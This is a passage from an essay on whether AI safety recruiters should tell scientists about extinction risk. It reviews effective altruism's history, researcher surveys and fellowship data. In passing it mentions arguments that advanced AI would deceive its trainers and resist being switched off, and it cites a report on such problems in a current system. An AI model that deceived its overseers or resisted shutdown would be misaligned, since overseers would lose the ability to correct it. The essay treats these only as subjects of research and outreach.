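The quotations do not establish such a plan. Yudkowsky was not one of CEA's founders, and nobody has publicly identified the pseudonymous leader who advised the student. The most important evidence about an actual founder is a 2012 message in which MacAskill wrote that, if one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, preventing it matters far more than relieving poverty. He added that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing. Weiss-Blatt reports all of this in the body of her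 article, but her conclusion repeats only the comparison, without the "if", as proof that relieving poverty had never been the real aim.

She also leaves out the members who said they had not felt tricked, and Gleiberman's statement that she has no doubt everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. Gleiberman is sometimes uncharitable herself. In 2021 Habryka wrote that his primary reason for not wanting the movement to abandon other causes was that doing so would break "some implicit promises" it had made to the outside world. Both writers present this as his only reason, and as a wish to protect the movement's image. But Habryka was taking the charge of bait-and-switch seriously, because he thought the movement should keep its promises even where he would rather spend the money elsewhere.

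Grant data are a better test of whether the movement's concern with poverty was only for show. For years global health received the largest share of its money. In 2018, GiveWell claimed to have directed more than $140 million to charities it considered highly effective. Someone who heard Singer speak and gave to a malaria charity got what they were offered, because the money paid for nets whatever the organisers of the talk thought about AI.

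The grants that the movement's leaders made themselves went to different causes. In the first round of CEA's EA Grants programme, the only round with published data, projects concerned with the long-term future received about 16 times as much as those on poverty and animal welfare combined. CEA also judged its grants to local groups mainly by how many members reached the interview stage for jobs or graduate programmes in priority areas, which it based on an 80,000 Hours list that leaned heavily towards the long term. A student who joined a university group to talk about poverty could therefore have met an organiser whose funding depended partly on changing the student's mind. Unless the organiser explained this, the student has a stronger complaint than the donor.

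MacAskill explains the change in emphasis by saying that he changed his mind. He wrote in 2022 that the thought of helping unknown future people had initially left him cold, and that it took him a long time to come round. Gleiberman considers the general story of a late conversion revisionist, and she is right about some of the founders. Ord, for example, says that Bostrom introduced him to existential risk in 2003, the day they met. But people can know about a cause without putting it first, and they can sincerely work on two causes while their ranking of them changes. In a critical account, *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, Crary (2026) takes a more moderate view than Weiss-Blatt, tracing the movement's origins to discussions about advanced AI but saying that it was not itself AI-oriented at the start.

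Some ambiguity was probably unavoidable. "Do the most good" leads to malaria nets if one thinks the far future is impossible to influence, and to AI safety if one thinks it is both possible to influence and overwhelmingly important. Sebo (2024) makes the related point that people who want to do the most good have to use this ultimate aim to choose nearer ones. But the ambiguity doesn't excuse those who knew which conclusion they had reached and advised others to keep it quiet. There is much better evidence that some influential members withheld their main concern for fear of putting people off than that anyone planned a bait-and-switch.

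### The Center for Applied Rationality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area that taught people to reason and plan better. It presented itself as "cause-neutral", meaning it did not favour any particular use of these skills. But it shared staff and office space with MIRI, and some supporters suspected that it favoured work on existential risk. One later described its role in the community as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk."

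Supporters said the neutral workshops had already helped AI safety. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, for example, attended workshops and then helped start the Future of Life Institute. Elon Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety after a conference the institute organised. If this account is right, CFAR had been an effective recruiter for AI safety while describing itself as something else.

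In December 2016 Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, announced that it would now focus on AI safety. She argued that the field was limited more by how well people thought together than by how many said they supported it. Several people who shared her fears about AI told her that this was why CFAR should stay neutral, because participants wary of AI safety might otherwise stay away. Salamon rejected this argument, which is the usual one for risk-agnostic framing. She answered that CFAR was too small to promote every use of rationality equally and would miss its best opportunities if it tried.

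She did promise to keep some of what people valued about neutrality. Staff would try to give participants all the information they would want, even if staff thought some of it misleading, and would introduce them to capable thinkers whatever those thinkers' views. CFAR should avoid any method that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". Recruiters of scientists could use the same test. If the neuroscientist would be just as keen on the lie detector after learning why the recruiter had called it a scientific puzzle, the recruiter has done little wrong.

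Salamon also admitted in a footnote that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 to create a cause-neutral organisation. She thought that poor planning caused most lapses of integrity, as when someone promises a friend a project by Tuesday and then doesn't finish it. She thought her own mistakes were mostly of this kind, and not the result of "strategic deviousness".

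Of the cases in these three histories, this one is the most like that of the engineer who was hired to work on cars and then told to study shutdown. The two colleagues joined to build one sort of organisation, and four years later it became another. Whether this was a bait-and-switch depends on what Salamon intended in 2012, and her own account is naturally favourable to her. Still, she volunteered the admission and said whom she had let down. If she is right about her motives, the colleagues suffered from vagueness about the organisation's purpose, which is probably more common than deceit and can waste as many years of people's time.

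Some readers were relieved that CFAR had become open about its goals, while others welcomed the openness but disliked the goals. At least two donors said they would stop giving, and one of them offered to give a neutral replacement more than they had ever given CFAR. This donor had already been holding back because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it promoted. A person who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be. They were interested in MIRI's ideas but sceptical of them, and embarrassed by AI safety's reputation.

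The most substantial objection came from a lawyer who had attended one of the earliest training camps. The lawyer appreciated Salamon's transparency but thought it insufficient. If nearly everyone at CFAR worked and socialised with people who feared AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the habits of thought that supported this fear. They would also have trouble noticing failure, because nobody outside the field can easily tell whether the danger from AI has fallen, whereas global warming can be tracked by measuring temperatures. The lawyer proposed running seminars on AI alongside general ones.

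A defender of the change replied that people can plan together more easily when each knows that the others are committed to AI safety, and that publicly claiming neutrality destroys this confidence. This is reasonable for a small team with a single aim, but it is a bad model for recruiting outside scientists, who are valuable partly because they don't share the team's assumptions. The lawyer's objection also shows that an organisation can be completely honest about its mission and still lose the people who would have told it that it was wrong.

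### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours began in 2011 by advising students on how to do good with their careers, and became known for suggesting that some of them take highly paid jobs and give away much of the money. Its preference for AI was public from 2016, but it still drew complaints. Sam Hilton, who had organised effective altruism groups, recalled in 2020 feeling that a careers coach there had "a hidden agenda" to push people into AI. Techdirt quotes this as part of its evidence of bait-and-switch.

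In March 2025, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It made the change because it thought that leading companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant, and that few people had worked on reducing them. Older material on other problems would stay online, but roughly 80 per cent of new podcasts and other content would concern AGI.

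That announcement appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the version for its own website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours wrote that companies might develop AGI "within the next decade". The two forecasts are compatible, and the difference may have a mundane explanation. But general readers got the less urgent forecast, much as AISI's applicants got milder language than readers of the Alignment Forum.

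Staff presented the change partly as a gain in clarity. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours hoped that an explicit focus would make the website more transparent about which problems the organisation considered most pressing. Some people elsewhere in the movement went further, saying that its outreach programmes had always, to some degree, measured success by how many people moved into AI, and were now simply being open about it. This defence of the new policy implies that earlier participants did not know how the organisers were judging success.

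One critic of the change disputed that history. The critic argued that the organisers of the outreach programmes had wanted people to do the most good, and that AI safety had been their best guess about how. Someone with a talent for reducing animal suffering might have done more good by working on that, and a good argument might have shown the organisers that they were wrong about AI. If the critic was right, the earlier openness was sincere, and the movement lost something by declaring the question settled. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours agreed that there were some worrying signs and wanted more research comparing causes. She thought it was hard to stay open to changing one's mind while focusing enough on a chosen aim to achieve anything.

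A newcomer was more suspicious, writing in *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that the change might be justified but that the organisation had shown too little transparency and sought too little input before making it. Others asked why it had not created a separate brand for AI careers and kept the older one as a neutral adviser. They thought readers might be confused to find old pages about many causes alongside new ones about AI, and that the organisation's credibility would suffer for years if AI progress stalled. Another member replied that this worry about reputation had been quietly holding back the movement's focus on AI, for better or worse. If so, some of the earlier reticence came from fear of looking foolish and had little to do with luring anyone.

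80,000 Hours changed what it offered at the same time as it changed how it described itself, so even a clear fall in its audience after March 2025 would not show that honesty drives people away. A reader who wanted advice about a career in global health would have had a reason to leave however the organisation announced the change.

The critic who disputed the history also thought the movement was becoming less candid in its courses for outsiders. The summary reading for an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work on AI safety, covered discrimination, copyright and worker exploitation before catastrophe. The critic had several times met people who had completed the course and seemed unaware that anyone was concerned about existential risk. The critic could see the appeal of giving talented people the course they wanted, helping them into a job, and trusting that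 enough of them would "catch on" once there.

That is a plan for a small bait-and-switch, but the critic was guessing at the organisers' reasoning and did not quote anyone who had adopted it. The graduates are better evidence, if the critic judged them correctly. They suggest that an introduction can be so broad that people finish it without knowing why its organisers care about the subject, even if no one meant to deceive them.

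### What is different about a scientist

These histories concern donors, students and staff, who had more to lose from a change of aim than an established scientist usually does. Gleiberman describes a 17-year-old who, within about a year of becoming involved in effective altruism, had received work experience at Bostrom's institute, an undergraduate scholarship, a $50,000 fellowship and a grant to leave school early and study in the movement's Oxford offices. Even if everyone was sincere, such a teenager would find it very hard to decide that the movement was wrong about AI. The neuroscientist, by contrast, has a laboratory, a university salary and colleagues who have never heard of the funder. If the funder wants to switch from lie detectors to something the neuroscientist considers science fiction, the neuroscientist can refuse and go back to recording from animals.

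Not everyone in the laboratory has this protection. A doctoral student whom the neuroscientist hires with the grant may have no other income and no reputation yet, and may know even less about where the money came from. A change of topic in the third year could hurt the student as much as CFAR's change hurt Salamon's colleagues. A recruiter who has been open with the neuroscientist should make sure the explanation also reaches the people the neuroscientist employs.

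The kind of offer also matters. People went to 80,000 Hours for advice on what to do with their lives, and to CFAR to learn how to think. Both had presented themselves as open to many answers, so a hidden preference for one answer would have undermined the service. A funder that advertises money for detecting lies in language models doesn't claim to have compared every use of a scientist's time. It also needs the detection method to work, whereas effective altruism's recruitment funnel succeeded only if people came to share the movement's priorities. In alignment, a course or careers service that offers scientists a general introduction to AI safety is a closer parallel, because they may rely on it to learn which problems matter.

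Established scientists can also change the organisation that recruits them. One reply to the critic of 80,000 Hours imagined an AI safety organisation that hires outsiders for their expertise and connections. The new hires alter its culture slightly, and some of the staff most worried about extinction dislike the change and leave. After this happens a few times, the organisation has the influence it wanted but no longer aims to use it against existential risk. Students rarely change their recruiters in this way, but a professor with a reputation and another job to return to easily could.

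## What researchers say when asked: interviews and surveys

Since 2022, a few people have tried to find out whether talk of extinction drives scientists away, and whether those who join without hearing it do work relevant to the danger. They have interviewed researchers, surveyed them and followed what they did next. Much of the evidence dates from before 2025, when AI systems could do far less and fewer academics had come across alignment, so researchers may well react differently now.

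### Reactions to talk of extinction

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, from short chats to invited talks, that Hobbhahn had as a student in Tübingen. He also took a poster inviting questions about AI safety to two gatherings of doctoral students. People took him less seriously when he began with existential risk. They tended to suspect that he wanted attention, or that he was using a tiny chance of an enormous disaster to force them to agree. He sympathised, because he would be just as sceptical of someone who claimed that overuse of fertiliser would wipe out humanity but could not say how. More people were interested when he began with a technical problem, such as researchers' inability to explain how a neural network reaches its decisions. He found it easier not to mention extinction unless someone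 asked.

This supports risk-agnostic framing less than it seems to, because Hobbhahn's technical pitch was rather alarming. He sometimes opened by saying that powerful systems would have an incentive to deceive the people training them, or by asking what could go wrong in ten years if nobody understood or could control a much better version of GPT-3, then a leading language model. In *Marius' alignment pitch*, the written version he gave to others, he says he prefers "uncontrollability" to "alignment" because it sounds less weird. He also suggests telling academics that researchers disagree about how much existential risk AI poses, and arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of AI going really badly is reason enough to work on safety full-time. A neuroscientist who heard all this would have a good idea of what Hobbhahn was afraid of. His experience is a reason to explain how things could go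 wrong before saying how badly, but it isn't a reason to leave out how badly.

It is also one person's impression, since Hobbhahn chose what to say to whom and judged the reactions himself. He may have been more convincing about neural networks than about existential risk. He acknowledges that his pitch had improved over the years and that becoming a doctoral student may have made people trust him more. Most of his listeners were doctoral students, and only a handful were professors. A commenter who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics reported much the same experience, except that conservatives were often quite responsive to arguments about existential risk, perhaps because they tend to see civilisation as fragile. This commenter recommended adapting the pitch to the listener's politics, for example by talking about algorithmic bias to people on the left. A recruiter who followed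 that advice without caring about bias would be doing what AI ethics researchers complain about.

A more systematic test came from Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences and had about 28 of them read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the ratings gave this order, from most to least popular:

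1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog posts on how AI systems change in kind as they grow
2. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about the risks
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman's answers to common arguments about alignment
5. A short essay by Stuart Russell
6. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research
7. Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard
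8. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from AI that seeks power

The two ends of the list fit Hobbhahn's experience. Carlsmith was among the most direct about extinction, while Steinhardt barely mentioned alignment. In written comments, researchers complained about speculation, philosophy and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers.

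But Gates's talk ranked near the top, and it was openly about existential risk. Gates spent the first 23 minutes on recent progress in AI and the case for taking the risk seriously, then described how nearly a hundred AI researchers had responded to that case. When people rated how much they liked each item, the talk averaged 5.4 and Steinhardt's posts 5.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mention of extinction alone therefore can't explain why these researchers were put off by Carlsmith's talk. They may have been more willing to listen once they knew what their colleagues thought, including the objections.

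There are other possible explanations. The researchers knew who had written each item, and one reader of the results suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, because people more readily call an idea "speculative" when it comes from someone they don't respect. They also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, although Gates thought they had criticised the talk freely. Everyone also went through the material in the same order, reaching Carlsmith after about an hour and Gates after about two and a half, by which time extinction may have seemed less outlandish.

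Several readers raised the more basic objection that researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts might have come first because they contained little that anyone would dispute. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish them and carry on as before. Someone who watched Gates's talk, the reader thought, would at least learn that alignment was a real field and why some people feared disaster. Another pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have come first. Gates and Burns did not ask whether anything had changed the researchers' minds. A recruiter who chose the most popular text could therefore be choosing the one that researchers found easiest to agree with.

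Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did test whether reading changed people's minds. The 111 respondents were mostly academics, with some engineers and a few AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts, assigned at random. Three of the texts were Russell's summary of the fears about alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI that did not mention extinction.

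On average, people became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the most dramatic text produced much the same response as the magazine article. This is weak evidence against the idea that frightening material provokes a strong backlash, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and a sample that small can reveal only large effects. Field measured opinions about AI, so even a clear result would not have shown whether the readers would join a project.

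The answers respondents gave before the reading are perhaps more useful to recruiters. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent thought people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These respondents could easily accept a colleague's wish to guard against catastrophe even if they thought the colleague overestimated the danger. A recruiter would therefore have little reason to hide that wish from them.

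Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources, or knew only the name. Those who knew the idea were a little less likely to think others overstated catastrophic risk. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, and the sample included AI safety researchers, who were both the best informed about it and the most worried. Sceptics who learned the concepts might therefore remain sceptical.

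The definition of "AI safety" can affect how many researchers support it. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Sixty-eight per cent wanted the field to have a higher priority. In a similar 2016 survey, whose definition listed research on long-term existential risks among its examples, 47 per cent did. Zhang and colleagues warn that the change of definition may explain the rise. If so, the broader wording attracted more support, but not necessarily for the same work, since someone who cared only about the safety of self-driving cars could agree that "AI safety" needed more attention.

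All these studies have a problem with self-selection, meaning that the people who take part differ from those who don't. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth responded. The non-profit Arkose offered experienced machine-learning professionals a call about AI safety, in which its staff openly introduced existential and catastrophic risks. Its emails had a response rate of 2.3 per cent. Scientists who find the whole subject ridiculous will probably delete an email like that and be missing from the results, though they are the people recruiters worry about when they decide not to mention extinction.

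### Interest and action

The largest set of interviews took place in February and March 2022, shortly before the pilot survey of introductory texts. Gates spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked when, if ever, they expected AI that could do all current human jobs, then discussed an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates asked whether they accepted that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this was dangerous. They were also asked whether such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, and some were asked whether they would work on alignment themselves.

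Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that very advanced AI would eventually arrive. They were fairly evenly divided on both arguments about danger. Some thought developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, while others thought testing would catch any failures before release. Only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment.

Gates emailed 86 of the interviewed researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* reports that 42 of the 82 (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are impressive for one conversation with a stranger, especially as Gates had openly discussed the danger with them. People disgusted by such talk would hardly have replied at this rate.

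They are weaker as evidence of persuasion. The interviewer was the one asking whether the interview had mattered, and people who have enjoyed a conversation like to say that it was worthwhile. This is an interviewer effect, a distortion caused by who asks and how. The follow-up question also did not specify the direction of the change, so a researcher who had become more convinced that the fears were exaggerated could truthfully have answered yes. Gates acknowledges that it is hard to know what the lasting effects or new actions were, although some researchers' comments suggested that they had taken the questions seriously.

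Gates asked 58 researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. The proportion among all interviewees was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later.

The most useful finding for recruiters is that people's stated interest did little to predict what they would do. Of the 55 researchers Gates asked about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested and three were already doing it. None of the 12 who later did something new at work was among them. This may be partly luck, since only about two of the 13 would have been expected to act if interest had made no difference. But the result gives no evidence that the people who sound keen are the ones who will follow through. Agreeing that AI was dangerous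 did not predict action either.

Gates thinks the researchers heard a narrower question than Gates intended, and considered whether they were free to take on a project that was close to their existing work and fitted their idea of alignment, which some understood as ethics. Those who were interested nearly always wanted more information, a specific research question or some incentive. Some who declined said they would need examples of the problem in current systems. AISI's report on Mythos 5 now provides one, so the same interviews might go differently today.

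Hobbhahn had similarly found that even people who accepted that AI safety was a very big problem, and knew how they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to relabel their existing topic. He thought this was understandable, because doctoral students have to publish to get their next job, and safety research was risky for an academic career at the time. He had more success suggesting work close to a person's own field. For example, a specialist in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding them, might study how to design better rewards.

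A short step is also easy to fake. Hobbhahn warns that people sometimes want credit for working on safety without doing so, and persuade themselves that their research is relevant. He admits that he once did this himself, and suggests pointing it out nicely whenever one notices it. That is sensible between colleagues, but a recruiter who has to fill a programme has less reason to point it out. Arkose staff wrote on Manifund, a funding site, that the field had become broad enough for them to find some overlap with most academics' research. They often stressed to academics that the work was respectable, could appear at top conferences and could attract grants. This approach makes it easier for scientists to join, but it would also bring the vision researcher with the blurred photographs into AI safety.

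Hobbhahn's other advice is to explain without trying to convince. At first he tried to persuade people that AI safety mattered enormously and that they should consider working on it. Most of these conversations felt like failures, since few people change their lives after one chat. He was also less open to criticism because he assumed he was right. He compares the effect on the listener to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses or an offer of a fake Gucci bag. Later he just explained why some people thought the subject important, described a few ways to contribute, and left the choice to the listener. He thought this was worth doing even with academics who would never change their research topic, because they review papers, teach students and influence funding.

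This advice is in tension with his preference for leaving out extinction, because explaining why some people work on AI safety is hard without saying what they fear. He seems to have handled this by starting with the technical problem and answering honestly when people asked about the rest. His approach did not depend on researchers eventually agreeing with him, unlike the plan to introduce them gradually to ideas that would later make them receptive.

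### What recruits go on to do

A fellowship could settle much of this by experiment. It could mention catastrophe in a random half of its invitations and compare how many scientists applied from each group. Two years later, reviewers who didn't know which invitation each person had received could judge whether that person's work was useful against loss of control. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or even a rough comparison of people recruited with and without talk of catastrophe. The available figures mostly come from programmes whose staff are open about the danger and have an interest in showing that their programmes succeed.

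Arkose, for example, reported that 78 per cent of the professionals it spoke to said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 per cent gave feedback, so those who said this were about 41 per cent of the 311 people Arkose called between December 2023 and June 2025. They answered immediately after the call, when they could report an intention but hardly a change in their work. When asked whether it had tracked careers or publications, Arkose shared some answers from a survey sent six months after the calls, but gave no individual cases, for privacy reasons. It closed in 2025 for lack of funding.

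Some of the best evidence on scientists from outside machine learning comes from PIBBSS, a fellowship for people who study intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems. In 2024 its fellows spent three months in London, each with a mentor from AI alignment. Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher, studied the "features" that interpretability researchers extract from a language model's internal activity, each supposed to represent a concept. He found that they tended to occur together in patterns rather than independently, which matters to anyone interpreting them one at a time. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematics professor at the University of Toronto, worked on a theory of how models develop during training and planned to continue the collaboration. Six of the eight mentors who rated their fellows' results gave them at least seven out of ten.

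These cases show that outsiders can contribute quickly, and that an openly stated concern with AI risk doesn't keep all of them away. They don't show whether PIBBSS would have attracted better scientists by saying less about risk. They also don't show what Clarke and Liokumovich would have done without the fellowship, though PIBBSS thinks Liokumovich might not have moved into the field. The fellows' projects varied in how directly they related to catastrophe. One fellow designed experiments to look for consciousness in language models, which could be important for reasons other than catastrophe.

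*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* follows a larger group of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including PIBBSS and MATS. Preliminary results suggest that around 80 per cent of the alumni still work in AI safety. But people who apply for a safety fellowship usually want to work in the field already, and the study had not yet examined how many of the alumni would be working in it without a fellowship.

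Among the fellowships, MATS has prompted the most direct argument about whether recruits need to fear extinction. Habryka claimed that by the end of a MATS programme, half the participants could not really say why AI might be an existential risk. A MATS team member replied that, in their experience, this was wrong. Someone who had attended both an early programme and a later one thought Habryka was partly right. They had met a few people in the later programme who seemed never to have thought about the question, though most were very concerned. Participants had to take an online course on the basics of AI safety before the early programme, but MATS had since dropped this requirement.

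The disagreement is partly about what motivates good work. One participant said that a person could build excellent tools for alignment research out of curiosity or professional pride. A critic answered that building more powerful AI would satisfy both motives at least as well, and often for more money. A training programme has little control over its graduates, so on this view it should choose people who will still care about the danger when nobody is supervising them. One mentor instead wanted people determined to understand how intelligence works, and thought concern about extinction was sometimes a good sign of that determination but distinct from it.

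MATS's own data offer a partial test. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) needs some caution because it is part of an unsigned working analysis that is not on the fellowship's own website. The summer 2026 programme asked its roughly 2,200 applicants to put a list of AI risks in order. Mentors ranked 15.1 per cent of the applicants whose order came closest to a reference order, compared with 3.8 per cent of those whose order was furthest from it. Most of the gap arose because applicants with low scores seldom reached the stage where mentors could consider them. A high score might reflect real concern, but it might also reflect good preparation, since someone who has read the right forums can guess the expected answer. A gifted neuroscientist who had never thought about AI risk would probably score badly.

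*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the same analysis, compares applications with mentors' later ratings in three earlier programmes. No feature of the applications was consistently a strong predictor of the ratings, including motivation to work on AI safety, which reviewers had scored in the two most recent programmes. This might encourage recruiters who don't ask about beliefs. However, each comparison covered only 55 to 67 people, all of whom had already passed the selection, so there may have been few unmotivated fellows to compare with the rest. The ratings also combined research ability with knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, so they can't show whether a very able sceptic produced more useful work than a less able researcher who believed in the mission.

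The same analysis reports on a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, most of whom worked at AI safety organisations. MATS data of this kind come with a warning that engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply. Readers also can't tell from an employer's name whether someone works on loss of control or on keeping chatbots polite.

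## Candour about motives: testimony and experiments

People who argue about candour have no direct comparison of candid and silent recruiters, so they rely on their own experience and on experiments that tested slightly different questions.

### The case for speaking plainly

In 2022 a LessWrong writer who feared an AI catastrophe argued that the danger wasn't taken seriously mainly because people who worried about it kept quiet. The writer thought most machine-learning researchers had barely heard the arguments, rather than weighed and rejected them. Their worried colleagues were afraid of sounding like science-fiction fans or seeming to attack their own field, and scientists have little tradition of changing their research because of what it might do to the world in thirty years. The writer wanted everyone with such worries to speak bluntly about them until the subject stopped seeming weird.

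A commenter who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory said that mentioning the long-term dangers over lunch was a faux pas. It distracted people from a hard problem, implied that work they cared about was harmful, and marked the speaker as one of "those LessWrong people". The commenter concluded that good arguments do little, because most engineers learn from the people around them which ethical problems are theirs. That seems to be a reason for respected colleagues to be candid, though not necessarily for strangers. That conclusion would also fit the popularity of Gates's talk about other researchers' views.

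If this account is right, a recruiter who leaves out extinction to avoid losing the neuroscientist helps keep the subject embarrassing. Each recruiter gains a little by not mentioning it, though all would be better off if everyone did. The widespread concern in Field's survey partly supports the account, but we don't know how many of the people who ignored the survey felt the same.

Also in 2022, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy wrote retreat attendees a memo on recruitment, and later published it. The officer led the funder's work on building the longtermist community, but thought recruiters who cared most about existential risk should talk more about that and less about effective altruism or longtermism. Many capable people dislike the movement's habit of doing ethics with numbers, or feel nothing for people in the very distant future. They might still act if told that a small group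 of reckless technologists could get them and their families killed.

The officer imagined recruiters waking up with no memory of their movement's history and then learning that a catastrophe might be close. The officer thought they would hardly start by teaching people a theory of altruism and hoping it led them to the danger. The officer also felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism while expecting them to end up somewhere more specific.

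The officer admitted that some evidence pointed the other way. Talk of existential risk alone had attracted relatively few of the people then working full-time on AI or biological risks, while a surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism. But recruiters had spent most of a decade talking about effective altruism, so most recruits would have come that way whichever approach worked better. The officer asked for experiments and a moderate shift of effort, which seems about right given how little anyone knew. One reader replied that if the movement had settled on a single message in the early 2010s and stopped teaching people to compare causes, it might have taken much longer to notice AI.

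A recruiter could follow this advice and still not be fully candid, for example by telling the neuroscientist about extinction without mentioning that the effective altruism movement was paying for the project. A scientist who disliked the movement would want to know about that connection. The officer didn't recommend hiding it, but some of the forum posts Ahmed described did.

### Soares and the book endorsements

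Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and the title fairly summarises their view of superhuman AI. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that blunt statements win more support than cautious ones because listeners are good at noticing embarrassment. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, people will treat the belief as shameful. He describes a dinner at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity within three years.

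Soares's main evidence is the response to the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry through distant personal connections, and most people they approached this way gave a solid endorsement. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book in private. He tried to keep a table of all the attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

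Soares also cites SB 1047, a Californian bill that, in his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While his friends were drafting it, he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. They did not take this advice. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the drafters concluded that Soares had been wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived.

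Soares thought the mildness was the problem. He pointed to remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who spoke of AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry or a favour to its biggest firms. Neither seemed to have understood that anyone was trying to prevent extinction. Soares asked why the bill's supporters were proposing annual reports if they expected everyone to die. He thinks people can tell when something is "fishy". But he concedes that the episode can't settle the dispute, because he and his friend each took it as support for what they already believed. The friend was later surprised by how impressive the book's endorsements were, but pointed out that courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

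Testimony like this is weak evidence, even from someone as frank as Soares. He decided whom to approach and how to interpret their reactions, and he was promoting a book at the time. People who found the argument absurd had little reason to write back. He had no milder version of the book for comparison, so he can't know how many of the same people would have endorsed that too. People who work in AI, the group most like the scientists recruiters want, were among the least forthcoming, and most declined to comment. They may have done so because of their employers, but their silence hardly shows that bluntness works on them. Hobbhahn's contrary experience, that academics took him less seriously when he began with extinction, has much the same weaknesses.

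Soares's advice is easier to combine with risk-agnostic framing than his tone suggests. He uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, and he is happy for a speaker to tell a senator that the two of them need not agree and can work together where their interests overlap. A recruiter could say almost the same thing to the neuroscientist. Soares objects to people who think the danger is large but say that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. This would be a poor compromise for a recruiter too, because it misrepresents what the recruiter believes and because talk of tiny chances of enormous disasters is what made Hobbhahn's listeners suspicious.

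Some of the people who replied to Soares supported speaking openly without accepting his forecast. One did not believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, but agreed that people should not sound ashamed of their concerns when they share them. Another warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, because the listener may feel stupid or decide that the speaker is an ideologue. This commenter recommended stating concerns plainly and signalling which are harder to accept. That is probably better advice than confidence alone when talking to a scientist, whose first instinct will be to look for the weak step in the argument.

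### What the public finds compelling

Message tests avoid some of these problems because researchers show the same set of messages to people who did not ask to hear them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as reasons to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

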